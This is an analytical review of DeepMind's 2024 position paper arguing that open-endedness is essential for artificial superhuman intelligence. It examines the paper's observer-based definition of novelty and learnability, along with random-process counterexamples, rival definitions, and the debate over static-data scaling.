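# "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence": the DeepMind position paper, its definition, its argument and its critics

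## What the paper claims and where the idea comes from

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human technology is another. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that any AI able to outdo humans across a wide range of tasks must have this capacity, and that researchers now have the ingredients to build it.

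Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis share first authorship. Their six co-authors are Jack Parker-Holder, Feryal Behbahani, Aditi Mavalankar, Yuge Shi, Tom Schaul and Tim Rocktäschel, and all eight worked at Google DeepMind in London. They posted the paper online in June 2024 and presented it in a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna on 25 July. In the conference proceedings, the title has the word "Position" in front of it. A position paper argues for one side of a question and need not report new results. This one contains a definition, an argument and a reading of existing systems, some of which Hughes and colleagues had helped to build, but no new experiments.

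### Two claims

The paper claims that open-endedness is "an essential property of any artificial superhuman intelligence". It calls a system open-ended if the system keeps producing outputs that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. The paper also claims that people could soon build such a system by combining today's large AI models with algorithms that search without a fixed end point.

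Either claim could be true without the other. If open-endedness is necessary but the ingredients are missing, superhuman AI is further off than recent progress suggests. Open-ended systems could also be feasible with current ingredients but be only one of several routes to superhuman AI. The authors are more confident about necessity than availability. They write that open-endedness "must be" a property of superhuman AI, but they believe only that there "may be" few steps left. Later writers have mostly taken up the necessity claim. For example, *Beyond Fixed Representations*, a July 2026 paper on open-ended AI, cites the work for that claim and for a definition based only on a system's outputs.

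The Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It means a model that developers train on broad data, usually at large scale, and can then adapt to many tasks. Language models such as GPT-3 are familiar examples. Hughes and colleagues have in mind training on a static dataset, where developers collect text and images from the internet beforehand and nothing the model does during training changes the collection. By contrast, when a program learns Go by playing against itself, the games it learns from change as it improves.

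For artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) the authors rely on a scale by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*. The scale rates an AI system on performance and on generality. Performance runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, up to "superhuman", which means better than 100% of humans. Generality is either narrow, for a clearly scoped task, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. ASI is the cell that is both superhuman and general, and in 2023 no system occupied it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow. So was AlphaZero, which plays board games. (Hughes and colleagues put AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo in the same narrow superhuman class, though Morris and colleagues had ranked it one level lower.)

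Morris and colleagues define the levels by what a system can do and deliberately leave out how it does it, so the necessity claim has to derive open-endedness from abilities alone. They also count learning new skills among the abilities that make a system general, so the definition already includes some of the learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar than Hughes and colleagues do. It requires an ASI to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, while they ask for a level "which no human can match". The necessity claim is probably easier to defend with the higher bar, because a community of scientists discovers things that none of its members could have found alone.

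### Roots in artificial life

The word "open-ended" came to AI largely from artificial life, a field that studies life in general by building lifelike systems, mostly in software. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes nature's inventiveness as the feature that most strongly separates living things from nonliving ones. Biologists have known since Darwin that evolution produces this inventiveness, so artificial-life researchers expected that a computer world with inheritance, mutation and selection might show something similar. They called the behaviour they hoped for open-ended evolution.

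Artificial life researchers were disappointed by their simulations of evolution. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) reviews the main attempts. In Tierra, from the early 1990s, the organisms are small programs that compete for a computer's processor time. Avida gives more processor time to organisms that can carry out certain computations, and its builders used it to show complex behaviours evolving out of simpler ones. By 2014 only one artificial world, Geb, had qualified as unbounded on a statistical test of how long advantageous genes persist. Critics dispute that result because the test assumes that a gene which survives selection must be useful. Soros and Stanley had little doubt that every algorithm so far had failed to fully reproduce what nature does, and they did not think lack of time alone explained the gap.

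The gap is still there. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the same kind of statistics to the Tree of Life Simulation, a world that Sinapayen had built. Its cumulative evolutionary activity could grow without bound, but the simulation only partly passed the tests.

The idea also comes from earlier thinking about intelligence. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "open-ended" to a 1969 text by a writer named Reader. Reader argued that because humans can master an unlimited range of tasks, no finite comparison of performance could prove a machine intelligent. A machine could keep up the imitation only "by also being open-ended", and for that it had to be able to learn. Hughes and colleagues made the same inference from an unlimited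 range of tasks to an open-ended machine in 2024, though their standard was surpassing humans rather than matching them.

The two lines met in work on general AI. *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration*, which Rocktäschel wrote with Jiang and Grefenstette in 2022, points out that an artificial ecosystem might produce many agents, each specialized in its own challenge. It proposes open-ended learning as a way to produce a single generalist agent instead. Hughes and colleagues build on this idea and add a formal definition of open-endedness.

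### The stepping-stone argument

The DeepMind paper builds on *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), which explains why a search without a goal might succeed. Search programs usually score each attempt by its closeness to the goal and keep the best. This fails when the intermediate steps, or stepping stones, look nothing like the goal. Lehman and Stanley's example is the woven finger trap, a tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers further in, which a score for closeness to freedom would penalize.

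Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards attempts for being different from earlier ones. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours. It scores a new behaviour *x* by its average distance to the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. A high ρ means that the search has rarely been near *x* before. The program selects high scorers to reproduce, and it checks for the goal only to know when to stop.

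Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots steered through mazes by small, evolving neural networks. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it ended up. In a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search and goal-seeking both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and goal-seeking about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, which attracted the goal-seeking search and trapped it. Novelty search solved that maze in 39 of 40 runs, while goal-seeking solved it in 3, no better than selecting robots at random, which solved it in 4.

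Another experiment in the same paper is cited less often but is perhaps more relevant to the DeepMind paper. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that a robot could leave the maze and enter empty space. Every spot there was new, but reaching it didn't help the robot learn to navigate mazes. Novelty search now succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-seeking in 2, a difference too small to be meaningful. Novelty search had worked well only when the walls kept robots away from trivial kinds of novelty.

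Hughes and colleagues say the field's main historical difficulty has been structuring a search so that it regularly finds things that are both new and interesting to people. They think this has changed because foundation models have absorbed a great deal of human writing, and with it some sense of what people find interesting. A model can therefore constrain a much larger search, as the walls constrained the search in the maze. It can also propose sensible variations on existing ideas, whereas older evolutionary programs mutated blindly. The maze results support the general point that pursuing a goal directly can fail, but they are weak evidence for any claim about superhuman AI. Whether a foundation model can still judge what people find interesting when it is far from its training data would have to be tested separately.

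### Earlier definitions

In an appendix the authors say that they took the stepping-stone idea and turned it into a definition. They compare it with two earlier attempts to pin the notion down. One is a list of four conditions that Soros and Stanley thought necessary for open-ended evolution:

1. An organism must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before it can reproduce. On Earth it has to build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.
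2. New organisms must create new ways of meeting the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Organisms must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. The possible size and complexity of organisms must have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley built an artificial world, Chromaria, to test the list of four conditions. Its coloured creatures each get one chance to settle, and may reproduce only if they find a spot that matches their colours. Successful settlers become part of the scenery, which creates new spots for others. When Soros and Stanley removed one of the four conditions, evolution in Chromaria stagnated. They left open whether the four together are enough.

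Hughes and colleagues find the list too narrow. It is written in terms of reproduction and organisms, so it cannot be applied to a program that plays Go or a laboratory that publishes papers. They present their own definition as a generalisation in which learnability replaces the minimal criterion, and growing novelty replaces new opportunities and unlimited complexity. Some of the correspondences are loose. For example, they match the requirement that organisms make their own decisions with a quite different rule, that the observer may not interfere with the system. The comparison also omits that Soros and Stanley were listing what a world needs in order to *become* open-ended, rather than defining open-endedness. Their definition was an older formula, the continual production of novelty.

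Sigaud and colleagues kept close to that formula and added an observer. By their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any moment, the process will at some later moment produce a "token" that is new from that observer's perspective. A token can be anything, such as a goal, a behaviour or an organism. The definition implies that the process must produce infinitely many distinct tokens, but very little else. Sigaud and colleagues point out that an endless series of counting goals (count to ten, then to eleven, and so on) would qualify for a naive observer. They accepted this deliberately because earlier accounts had bundled open-endedness with autonomy, curiosity and other traits, and they wanted to isolate one elementary property. They left it to more demanding observers to insist on "interestingly new" tokens.

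"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" objects that Sigaud and colleagues do not say what makes a token new to an observer, and that a television showing static might therefore count as open-ended, since its picture never repeats. To fill this gap, the paper gives the observer a predictive model that learns from everything the system has produced so far, and defines both novelty and learnability by that model's errors.

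### Can anyone measure it?

Some researchers in artificial life think this whole enterprise is mistaken. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reports a definition by Banzhaf and others that explains the objection. Under this definition, an open-ended system has to keep producing things that force its observers to change their model of it. A system that only produces new instances of known types does not qualify, because it is exploring a space laid out in advance.

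Stepney and Hickinbotham argued that any measure depends on a model of the system, and that an open-ended system will eventually change in ways that neither the model nor the measure can capture. They concluded that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms behind open-endedness rather than merely try to quantify it. They still use measures in their own work. According to *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), they analysed an arms race against parasites in an artificial chemistry called Stringmol, starting with general-purpose measures and then devising new ones for the particular innovations that appeared.

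Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed. Given one observer and one way of scoring predictions, whether a system is open-ended for that observer is a matter of fact, which can be studied by proving theorems or by testing how well people predict what the system will do next. They suggest that human raters, language models or a purpose-built learning algorithm could act as judges. They also raise, but leave open, the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simple ones.

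The reply deals well with the worry that open-endedness is subjective, but it is less clear that it answers Stepney and Hickinbotham. The observer in the DeepMind definition can revise its model as it learns, which meets part of their objection. But the paper also requires the observer to choose its scoring rule in advance, without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could find open-endedness anywhere by ignoring what the system produced. Such a rule may miss a kind of novelty that nobody foresaw. For example, a rule that scores Go programs by their win rate would not detect that a program had begun to invent new games.

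Researchers have not settled on a definition of open-endedness. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes that they have no agreed standard for measuring it, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) describes its definition as debated. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) lists Hughes and colleagues among those who define open-endedness through an observer, and argues that no rigorous definition exists yet.

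## How the paper defines open-endedness, and whether the definition works

Hughes and colleagues picture a system that produces artifacts one after another. An observer who has seen the first *t* artifacts predicts a later one, number *T*, and ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the error of that prediction. E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] is the average error over whatever chance the system involves. The system is open-ended for this observer if the errors meet two conditions:

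- Novelty: for all *t* and all *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for all *T* > *t′* > *t*, E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] > E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)].

The novelty condition freezes the observer's knowledge at some moment and looks ahead. Whichever future artifact one picks, a still later one must be harder to predict. The learnability condition holds the target fixed and lets the observer keep watching, which must always bring the error down. The errors in this table meet both conditions, if the pattern continues forever:

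| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 2 | Error on artifact 3 | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 |

The errors rise along each row, which gives novelty, and fall down each column, which gives learnability.

Novelty is less demanding than learnability. Artifacts may become easier to predict for a while, as long as a harder one always comes later. Learnability requires every new artifact to make every later one easier to predict, so a single uninformative artifact disqualifies the system. The paper calls this "rather strict" and suggests an alternative that allows a small probability δ that the prediction error doesn't fall.

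The position paper's informal example is a student who reads the papers produced by another research lab, which are the lab's artifacts. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still. Reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising. The student pays attention to a paper's methods and ignores its font. In the definition, "interesting" means only that the observer's error measure covers the features the observer wants to learn about. An appendix restates the definition in terms of compression, replacing prediction error with the number of bits needed to encode an artifact, and conjectures that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

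### Noisy televisions and unfamiliar aircraft

The definition is meant to exclude pure noise, a long-standing problem for machine-learning programs that explore by seeking out whatever they predict badly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes how such a program can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the picture stays unpredictable though watching it teaches the program nothing.

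Hughes and colleagues say that static is learnable at first, while the observer works out how the noise is distributed, and then stops being novel. But suppose that each reading of the screen's brightness varies around an unknown average with variance 1, and that the observer predicts the average of the readings so far. After *t* readings, the expected squared error is 1 + 1/*t* for every future reading. The error falls as *t* grows, so the static is learnable, but it doesn't change with *T*, so by the formula the static was never novel. The television is not open-ended on either account.

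The authors' next example is a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. The observer keeps meeting something new, but earlier channels give no clue about the next one, so the system is novel and not learnable. (Strictly, the novelty here depends on how the channels are chosen. If every future channel comes from the same lottery, they are all equally unpredictable in advance, and the formula requires some to be worse than others.)

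Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. The paper's example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never grasp the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace could understand the designs but might find nothing new. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable, so of the three observers, the system is open-ended only for the student.

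### AlphaGo, AdA and POET

The paper then applies the definition to three existing systems and classifies each as open-ended for human observers, though narrow. The first is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose artifacts are the successive strategies it developed by playing against itself. These strategies are novel because they include moves that a professional would rarely make but that beat the best players. They are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play can improve their results against it. AlphaGo then finds further strategies that beat even those people.

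Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on what the observer already knows. The authors imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and predicts how often each new version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, will win against it. No version would surprise the oracle. An average player would eventually find the program's style too strange to learn from. The authors say such systems remain open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. An open-ended system can also leave strategies unexplored. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

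AlphaGo also illustrates what the authors call a proxy observer, a judge of novelty and learnability that is built into the system and guides it. In self-play, the program plays against its own strategy, finds moves that defeat it and learns from them. A proxy observer is useful to people only if its judgement resembles theirs. The authors think humans found AlphaGo's discoveries novel and learnable largely because humans invented the game.

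AdA, another DeepMind system, is an agent that learns to solve tasks in simulated 3D worlds. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team introduced it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Each task combines a landscape with a game. Under one possible rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come near each other, and other objects appear. Some rules may be hidden, so AdA has to experiment. Training favours tasks at the edge of AdA's current ability. On 30 hand-made test tasks, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players did.

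For AdA, the artifacts are snapshots of the agent during training, and the observer tries to predict what later snapshots will be able to do. Hughes and colleagues say there are 25 billion task variants and that novelty starts to flatten after about a month of training. The AdA team sampled that pool of 25 billion in advance, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, but the full space holds more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The one-month figure is an estimate from learning curves, which measure scores on tasks rather than an observer's prediction errors. The AdA team reported that improvement had slowed but that training had not converged.

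The paper uses AdA to introduce a time horizon. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if the conditions hold for all *t* and *T* below τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however large τ becomes. As written, no system can meet the finite version, because novelty requires every artifact to have a more surprising successor, and the last artifact before the horizon has no successor within it. One easy fix is to require a more surprising successor only for artifacts well before the horizon, but the definition needs some such change before anyone can apply it to a real system.

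Whether a system stays open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty may find them open-ended for a long time. But eventually the reader forgets what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder again, and learnability fails. A reader who kept to a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography would instead run out of articles, and novelty would fail. The authors add that an ASI might have a much better memory than people do, and so might judge itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow it.

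The remaining system is POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. It generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a walker on each. New courses are random variations on old ones, and POET keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It occasionally tries a walker from one course on another, which lets walkers master courses they could not learn by training on them directly.

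POET comes closest to having had its novelty measured. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counts the courses that were new, suitably difficult and eventually solved. For the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, described every course, which limited the possibilities. The improved version generates courses with small neural networks that can represent any landscape. Its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, although Wang and colleagues expected it to flatten eventually because a walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses. The measure uses POET's own walkers, not people's predictions, to determine which courses are new and solvable, so it corresponds to a proxy observer.

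Hughes and colleagues therefore have to argue that POET is open-ended for a human observer. They say it is novel because mutation produces unpredictable courses, and learnable because each mutation is small, so the observer can predict a course's features well from its ancestors. The same reasoning also applies to cases they did not intend to include.

### Random processes that pass the test

Any process that changes by small random steps is easier to predict a short way ahead than a long way ahead. Take a tally that goes up by 1 when a fair coin lands heads and down by 1 when it lands tails. The best prediction of any future tally is the current one. Each toss between now and then adds 1 to the expected squared error, so

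E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] = *T* − *t*

These are the errors in the table above. They grow as *T* increases and shrink as *t* approaches *T*, so the tally meets both conditions and is infinitely open-ended.

One might reply that the tally can at least wander off to numbers it has never reached before. The next process cannot even do that in any meaningful way. Let

*X*(*t*+1) = 0.5 *X*(*t*) + noise

where the noise has variance 1, the process has settled into its long-run behaviour and the observer knows the rule. It resembles a day's departure from the normal temperature, about half of which carries over to the next day. The best prediction *k* steps ahead is 0.5ᵏ times the current value, and the expected squared error is the sum of the first *k* terms of 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …. This is 1 for one step, 1.25 for two and 1.3125 for three, and it approaches 1.333 without ever reaching it. Since the error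 always rises with distance, this process also passes both conditions. Yet it hovers around zero forever, and its next thousand years will look like its last thousand.

In both examples, the observer already knows everything about how the process works and learns only its current state from each new value. The second example also shows that the novelty condition guarantees little. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition and infer that an open-ended system's outputs will increasingly diverge from earlier ones. This doesn't follow from the two conditions, though it may be true of the AI systems they have in mind.

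The loophole comes from irreducible randomness. Hughes and colleagues say that taking an average "collapses" this randomness, but averaging only turns it into a number. With the noisy television, that number is the same for every future picture, so it makes no difference to novelty. In the tally and temperature examples, the number grows as predictions reach further into the future, and the definition counts that growth as novelty.

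An appendix to the paper contains a partial fix, which is to subtract an estimate of the irreducible randomness from the error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) does this with a single network that predicts its next observation and estimates how noisy that observation will be. The paper offers the subtraction as a practical aid for when an average has to be estimated from data, but the examples suggest that the definition itself needs it. The definition should subtract the error that a predictor would still make if it knew the rule perfectly and had seen the same *t* artifacts. This leaves (*T* − *t*) − (*T* − *t*) = 0 for the tally, and 0 at every distance for the temperature process. Errors that are always zero neither rise nor fall, so both processes fail both conditions. Subtracting only the randomness of the final toss would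 leave the tally with an error of *T* − *t* − 1, and it would still pass.

The suggested alternative with δ would also exclude the tally, but for a bad reason. A prediction made one toss ahead always has a squared error of 1, while a prediction made two tosses ahead has a squared error of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Seeing one more toss therefore makes the prediction worse half the time, which is too often for a small δ. The alternative would exclude almost any system with much noise for the same reason, including systems that an observer is steadily learning to understand.

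Even a perfect subtraction lets some dull processes through. Suppose that the coin is biased and the observer doesn't know by how much, so they estimate the average step from the first *t* tosses. Any mistake in the estimate is multiplied by the number of tosses still to come. If σ² is the variance of a single step, the error that remains after the subtraction is

σ²(*T* − *t*)²/*t*

This grows with *T* and shrinks with *t*, so the biased tally satisfies the repaired definition indefinitely, even though the observer has only one number to learn. A further condition could exclude the tally, such as requiring that the remaining error a fixed number of steps ahead not shrink to zero as *t* grows. The tally's remaining error *k* steps ahead is σ²*k*²/*t*, which does shrink to zero.

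The repair is also hard to carry out. Hou and colleagues call it "extremely challenging" to tell irreducible randomness apart from ignorance, and most existing methods need strong assumptions or a lot of data. Whether something looks random can also depend on the observer's computing power. A well-encrypted message looks like static to anyone without the key, even if nothing in it is random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. This might suit the definition better than subtraction, since it measures what there is to learn.

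The definition is still useful because it distinguishes a research lab from a television and clarifies what people disagree about when they dispute whether something is open-ended. But meeting its two conditions as written is weak evidence that a system is inventive. The same problem affects the paper's claim that models trained on static data cannot be open-ended, which assumes that a process whose statistics never change must eventually stop being novel. The temperature process is a counterexample, because its statistics never change yet it remains novel in the paper's sense.

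### Novelty without improvement

Zhu and Van Roy make a different objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They argue that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable strategies without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. They want a definition under which an agent has to keep learning to keep improving.

They work with bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an uncertain reward, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Their central quantity is the bit-equivalent of a level of reward: the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with that expected reward. In symbols,

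*B*(ρ) = inf I(θ; *A*), over all ways of choosing *A* with expected reward at least ρ

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, *A* is the chosen action and I is the mutual information between them. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, keeps growing in proportion to the time spent.

A finite set of actions can never satisfy this. With eight slot machines, three bits are enough to identify the best one, and no reward can require more information than that. In general, the bit-equivalent cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. The gambler can keep collecting data about the machines forever, but the data stop being useful. Infinitely many machines do not satisfy it either if their payouts are unrelated, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

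Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is the "insatiable linear bandit", which can be pictured as an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the agent's reward is the sum of the values of the switches it turns on, plus noise. About one in six switches has a positive value, and the rest reduce the reward. An agent that knew the first *m* values and turned on only the positive ones would earn about 0.083*m* on average, so earning more always means learning about more switches. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess consistent with the evidence, fails here because it would turn on infinitely many switches at once. An agent that considers only a fixed number of switches eventually stops improving. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by gradually considering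 more switches. They also show that rewards need not grow without limit, since a version with only two possible rewards is open-ended too.

Zhu and Van Roy's definition gives a much clearer account of progress, but it applies to environments, whereas Hughes and colleagues classify streams of output as seen by an observer. The same case can therefore be open-ended under one definition and not the other, without contradiction. Go has a finite, though astronomically large, number of complete strategies, so it is not open-ended under Zhu and Van Roy's definition if each strategy counts as one action. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, AlphaGo's sequence of strategies could still be open-ended to a human observer for as long as any human could watch. Zhu and Van Roy's definition also covers only bandits so far, where actions have no lasting effect on the environment, so it cannot yet be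 applied to a research lab or to evolution.

Their objection is weaker if the observer's error measures performance. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 definition this way. It trains an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, for example in the cooking game Overcooked, by repeatedly generating new teammates that the agent works with badly. The teammates are the artifacts and the agent is the observer. The error is the agent's regret, meaning how far its score with a teammate falls short of what the best possible partner would achieve, so getting better at "predicting" teammates means cooperating better with them.

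The ROTATE paper argues that its method is open-ended by this standard, but the argument has gaps. It says novelty holds "by construction" because every new teammate is trained to maximize the agent's regret. But each teammate is trained against the latest version of the agent, which does not ensure that it would be harder for an earlier version than the previous teammate was. For learnability, the paper cites the agent's rising scores with a fixed set of test partners. These scores are good evidence of improvement, but they do not show that regret falls for every future teammate. In most tasks, the highest regret that new teammates could cause declined from one round to the next, as the agent became more robust and challenging teammates became harder to produce.

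## Does superintelligence need open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues make their case in running prose. As numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. An ASI outdoes every human at a wide range of tasks.
2. People, individually and as a society, gain new knowledge through open-ended discovery.
3. So an ASI must be open-ended.
4. A model trained on a static dataset cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset.
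5. Scaling up models on passively collected data will soon stop paying off, and will not reach ASI.
6. So developers must add open-ended methods.

The first three steps are about what a finished ASI can do, and there "open-ended" describes an ability to keep discovering things. In the last three, which are about how to build an ASI, it describes a way of training. A system could have either one without the other. AlphaGo's training produced a long series of surprising strategies, but the trained program plays one fixed strategy. Conversely, a model trained once on a fixed collection of text might be able to design experiments, run them, keep notes and go on making discoveries for years.

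The paper calls open-endedness "fundamentally an experiential process", because a system can keep surprising and teaching an observer only if it adapts to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. This is a good reason to think an ASI must keep adapting while it works, but a weaker reason to think its training must have been open-ended, since a trained model can also adapt by reading its own notes.

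### Is discovery one of the tasks?

People gain knowledge through open-ended discovery, but a machine might surpass them by other means, as aircraft outpace birds without flapping. A system that beat every human at every task people do today, and then never discovered anything new, would seem to be superhuman without being open-ended. The natural reply is that discovery is one of those tasks. Scientists and engineers do it for a living, and a system that had stopped discovering things would eventually fall behind them.

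With this reply, most of the argument holds. However, Hughes and colleagues require only a wide range of tasks, which might not include research. A system would also need to outdo human researchers only for a limited time. If it made better discoveries than every scientist for 200 years and then ran out of ideas, few people would deny that it had been superhuman. The argument therefore supports the need for open-endedness over a long horizon, but not for endless discovery.

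### Open-ended to whom?

Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers. But an ASI might produce work that no human could follow. They accept that such a system "would no longer be open-ended for human observers", because people could not learn from it. It would still outdo people, so an ASI need not be open-ended for human observers.

Choosing another observer could repair the thesis, and the best candidate is probably the ASI itself. Accepting any observer at all would be too lax, because a tally of coin tosses passes the test for someone who understands it perfectly. A system that makes discoveries cannot predict them in detail beforehand, or it would already have made them, and its earlier findings should help it reach later ones. The thesis is plausible on this reading, but it is no longer a claim about people.

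The alternative is to restrict the thesis to an ASI that people can learn from. The paper leans towards this when it concludes that progress towards ASI requires systems that are open-ended "for a human observer". Open-endedness then becomes a condition for an ASI to be worth having. That may well be right, but the reasons for it are usefulness and safety, and it does not follow from superhuman performance.

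### Models of static data

The paper argues that foundation models, like television static, are not open-ended because an observer will eventually find nothing new in what they produce. This happens as the observer learns the data a model was trained on, which must be learnable because the model learned it.

This argument holds foundation models to a stricter standard than AlphaGo. For AlphaGo, the artifacts are successive versions of the program during training, and the observer is a human. For foundation models, the artifacts are the outputs of a finished model, and the observer can model the whole training set, which no human can do. An equally well-informed observer would find nothing new in AlphaGo either. If the artifacts were successive versions of a language model, just as AdA's were snapshots of the agent, the series might well be open-ended, at least for a while, for a person trying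 to predict what the next version could do.

An observer can also know the data without knowing what follows from it, just as someone can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing its theorems. A model that reasons for a long time may reach conclusions that its training data imply but do not state, and an observer could not predict them without doing similar reasoning.

Hughes and colleagues concede that a foundation model's dataset is not really fixed, because developers periodically retrain the model on new data, including data from its own interactions. They also grant that a model's output depends on its context, the text it is processing, and that this "breaks the logic" of their argument. In principle, a model could keep recombining ideas in its context if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid.

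*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents have limited food and lifespans, and write texts that outlast them. The agents' models don't change, so any lasting growth in complexity has to come from the texts they leave behind.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" also concedes that a sufficient dataset could exist. Any future ASI will have consumed some total amount of data, which someone could in principle have assembled beforehand. The paper claims only that developers are "unlikely" to be able to collect it efficiently in advance, because people seldom keep a full record of how ideas and inventions develop. This claim about efficiency is much weaker than the title suggests.

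Training has also changed since 2024. *From AGI to ASI* reports that later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have begun to match or exceed the computing power used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The argument about static data therefore applies to only part of how developers now build leading models.

### Has scaling reached a plateau?

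In 2024 Hughes and colleagues believed that the gains from scaling on passive data alone "will soon plateau", citing a projection that developers would soon run out of high-quality text and images. *From AGI to ASI* similarly estimates that high-quality text will run out later this decade, but it also describes ways around the shortage. For example, a model can use extra computation to improve its answers, and developers can train the next model on the improved answers. The paper concludes that a lack of data may slow progress without stopping it.

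Pretraining has not reached a plateau. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation organisation METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

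It is harder to tell whether passive data alone produced the gains. Larger models, better algorithms and training text written by other models would all lower the loss. Going by standard scaling laws, which predict loss from model size, data and computing power, the gains should have slowed, so something besides scale probably contributed. The forecast was wrong if it meant that pretraining would soon stop improving, but it may have meant only that more of the same human data would stop helping, which these figures do not test.

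Developers rarely scale up without changing anything else. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together, these multiply "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing the most.

The same DeepMind report lists scaling as one of four pathways from human-level AI to ASI. The others are new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Its case for scaling is that developers could run millions of copies of a human-level system at high speed. Each copy would be no more capable than a person, but together they might well amount to an ASI. The group would presumably make discoveries, which fits the claim that an ASI is open-ended. But creating an ASI this way would weaken the claim that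 developers need open-ended training methods.

### Four routes and what people have built

Hughes and colleagues sketch four overlapping ways to combine foundation models with open-ended search. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its actions, and a language model could steer it towards things that people find new and interesting. In self-improvement, a model generates answers, criticizes them and learns from the better ones. Task generation keeps adjusting an agent's tasks so that they stay hard but learnable, perhaps inside worlds that a video model simulates. In evolutionary search, a language model proposes sensible changes to a text or program, and the search builds on the variants that do best.

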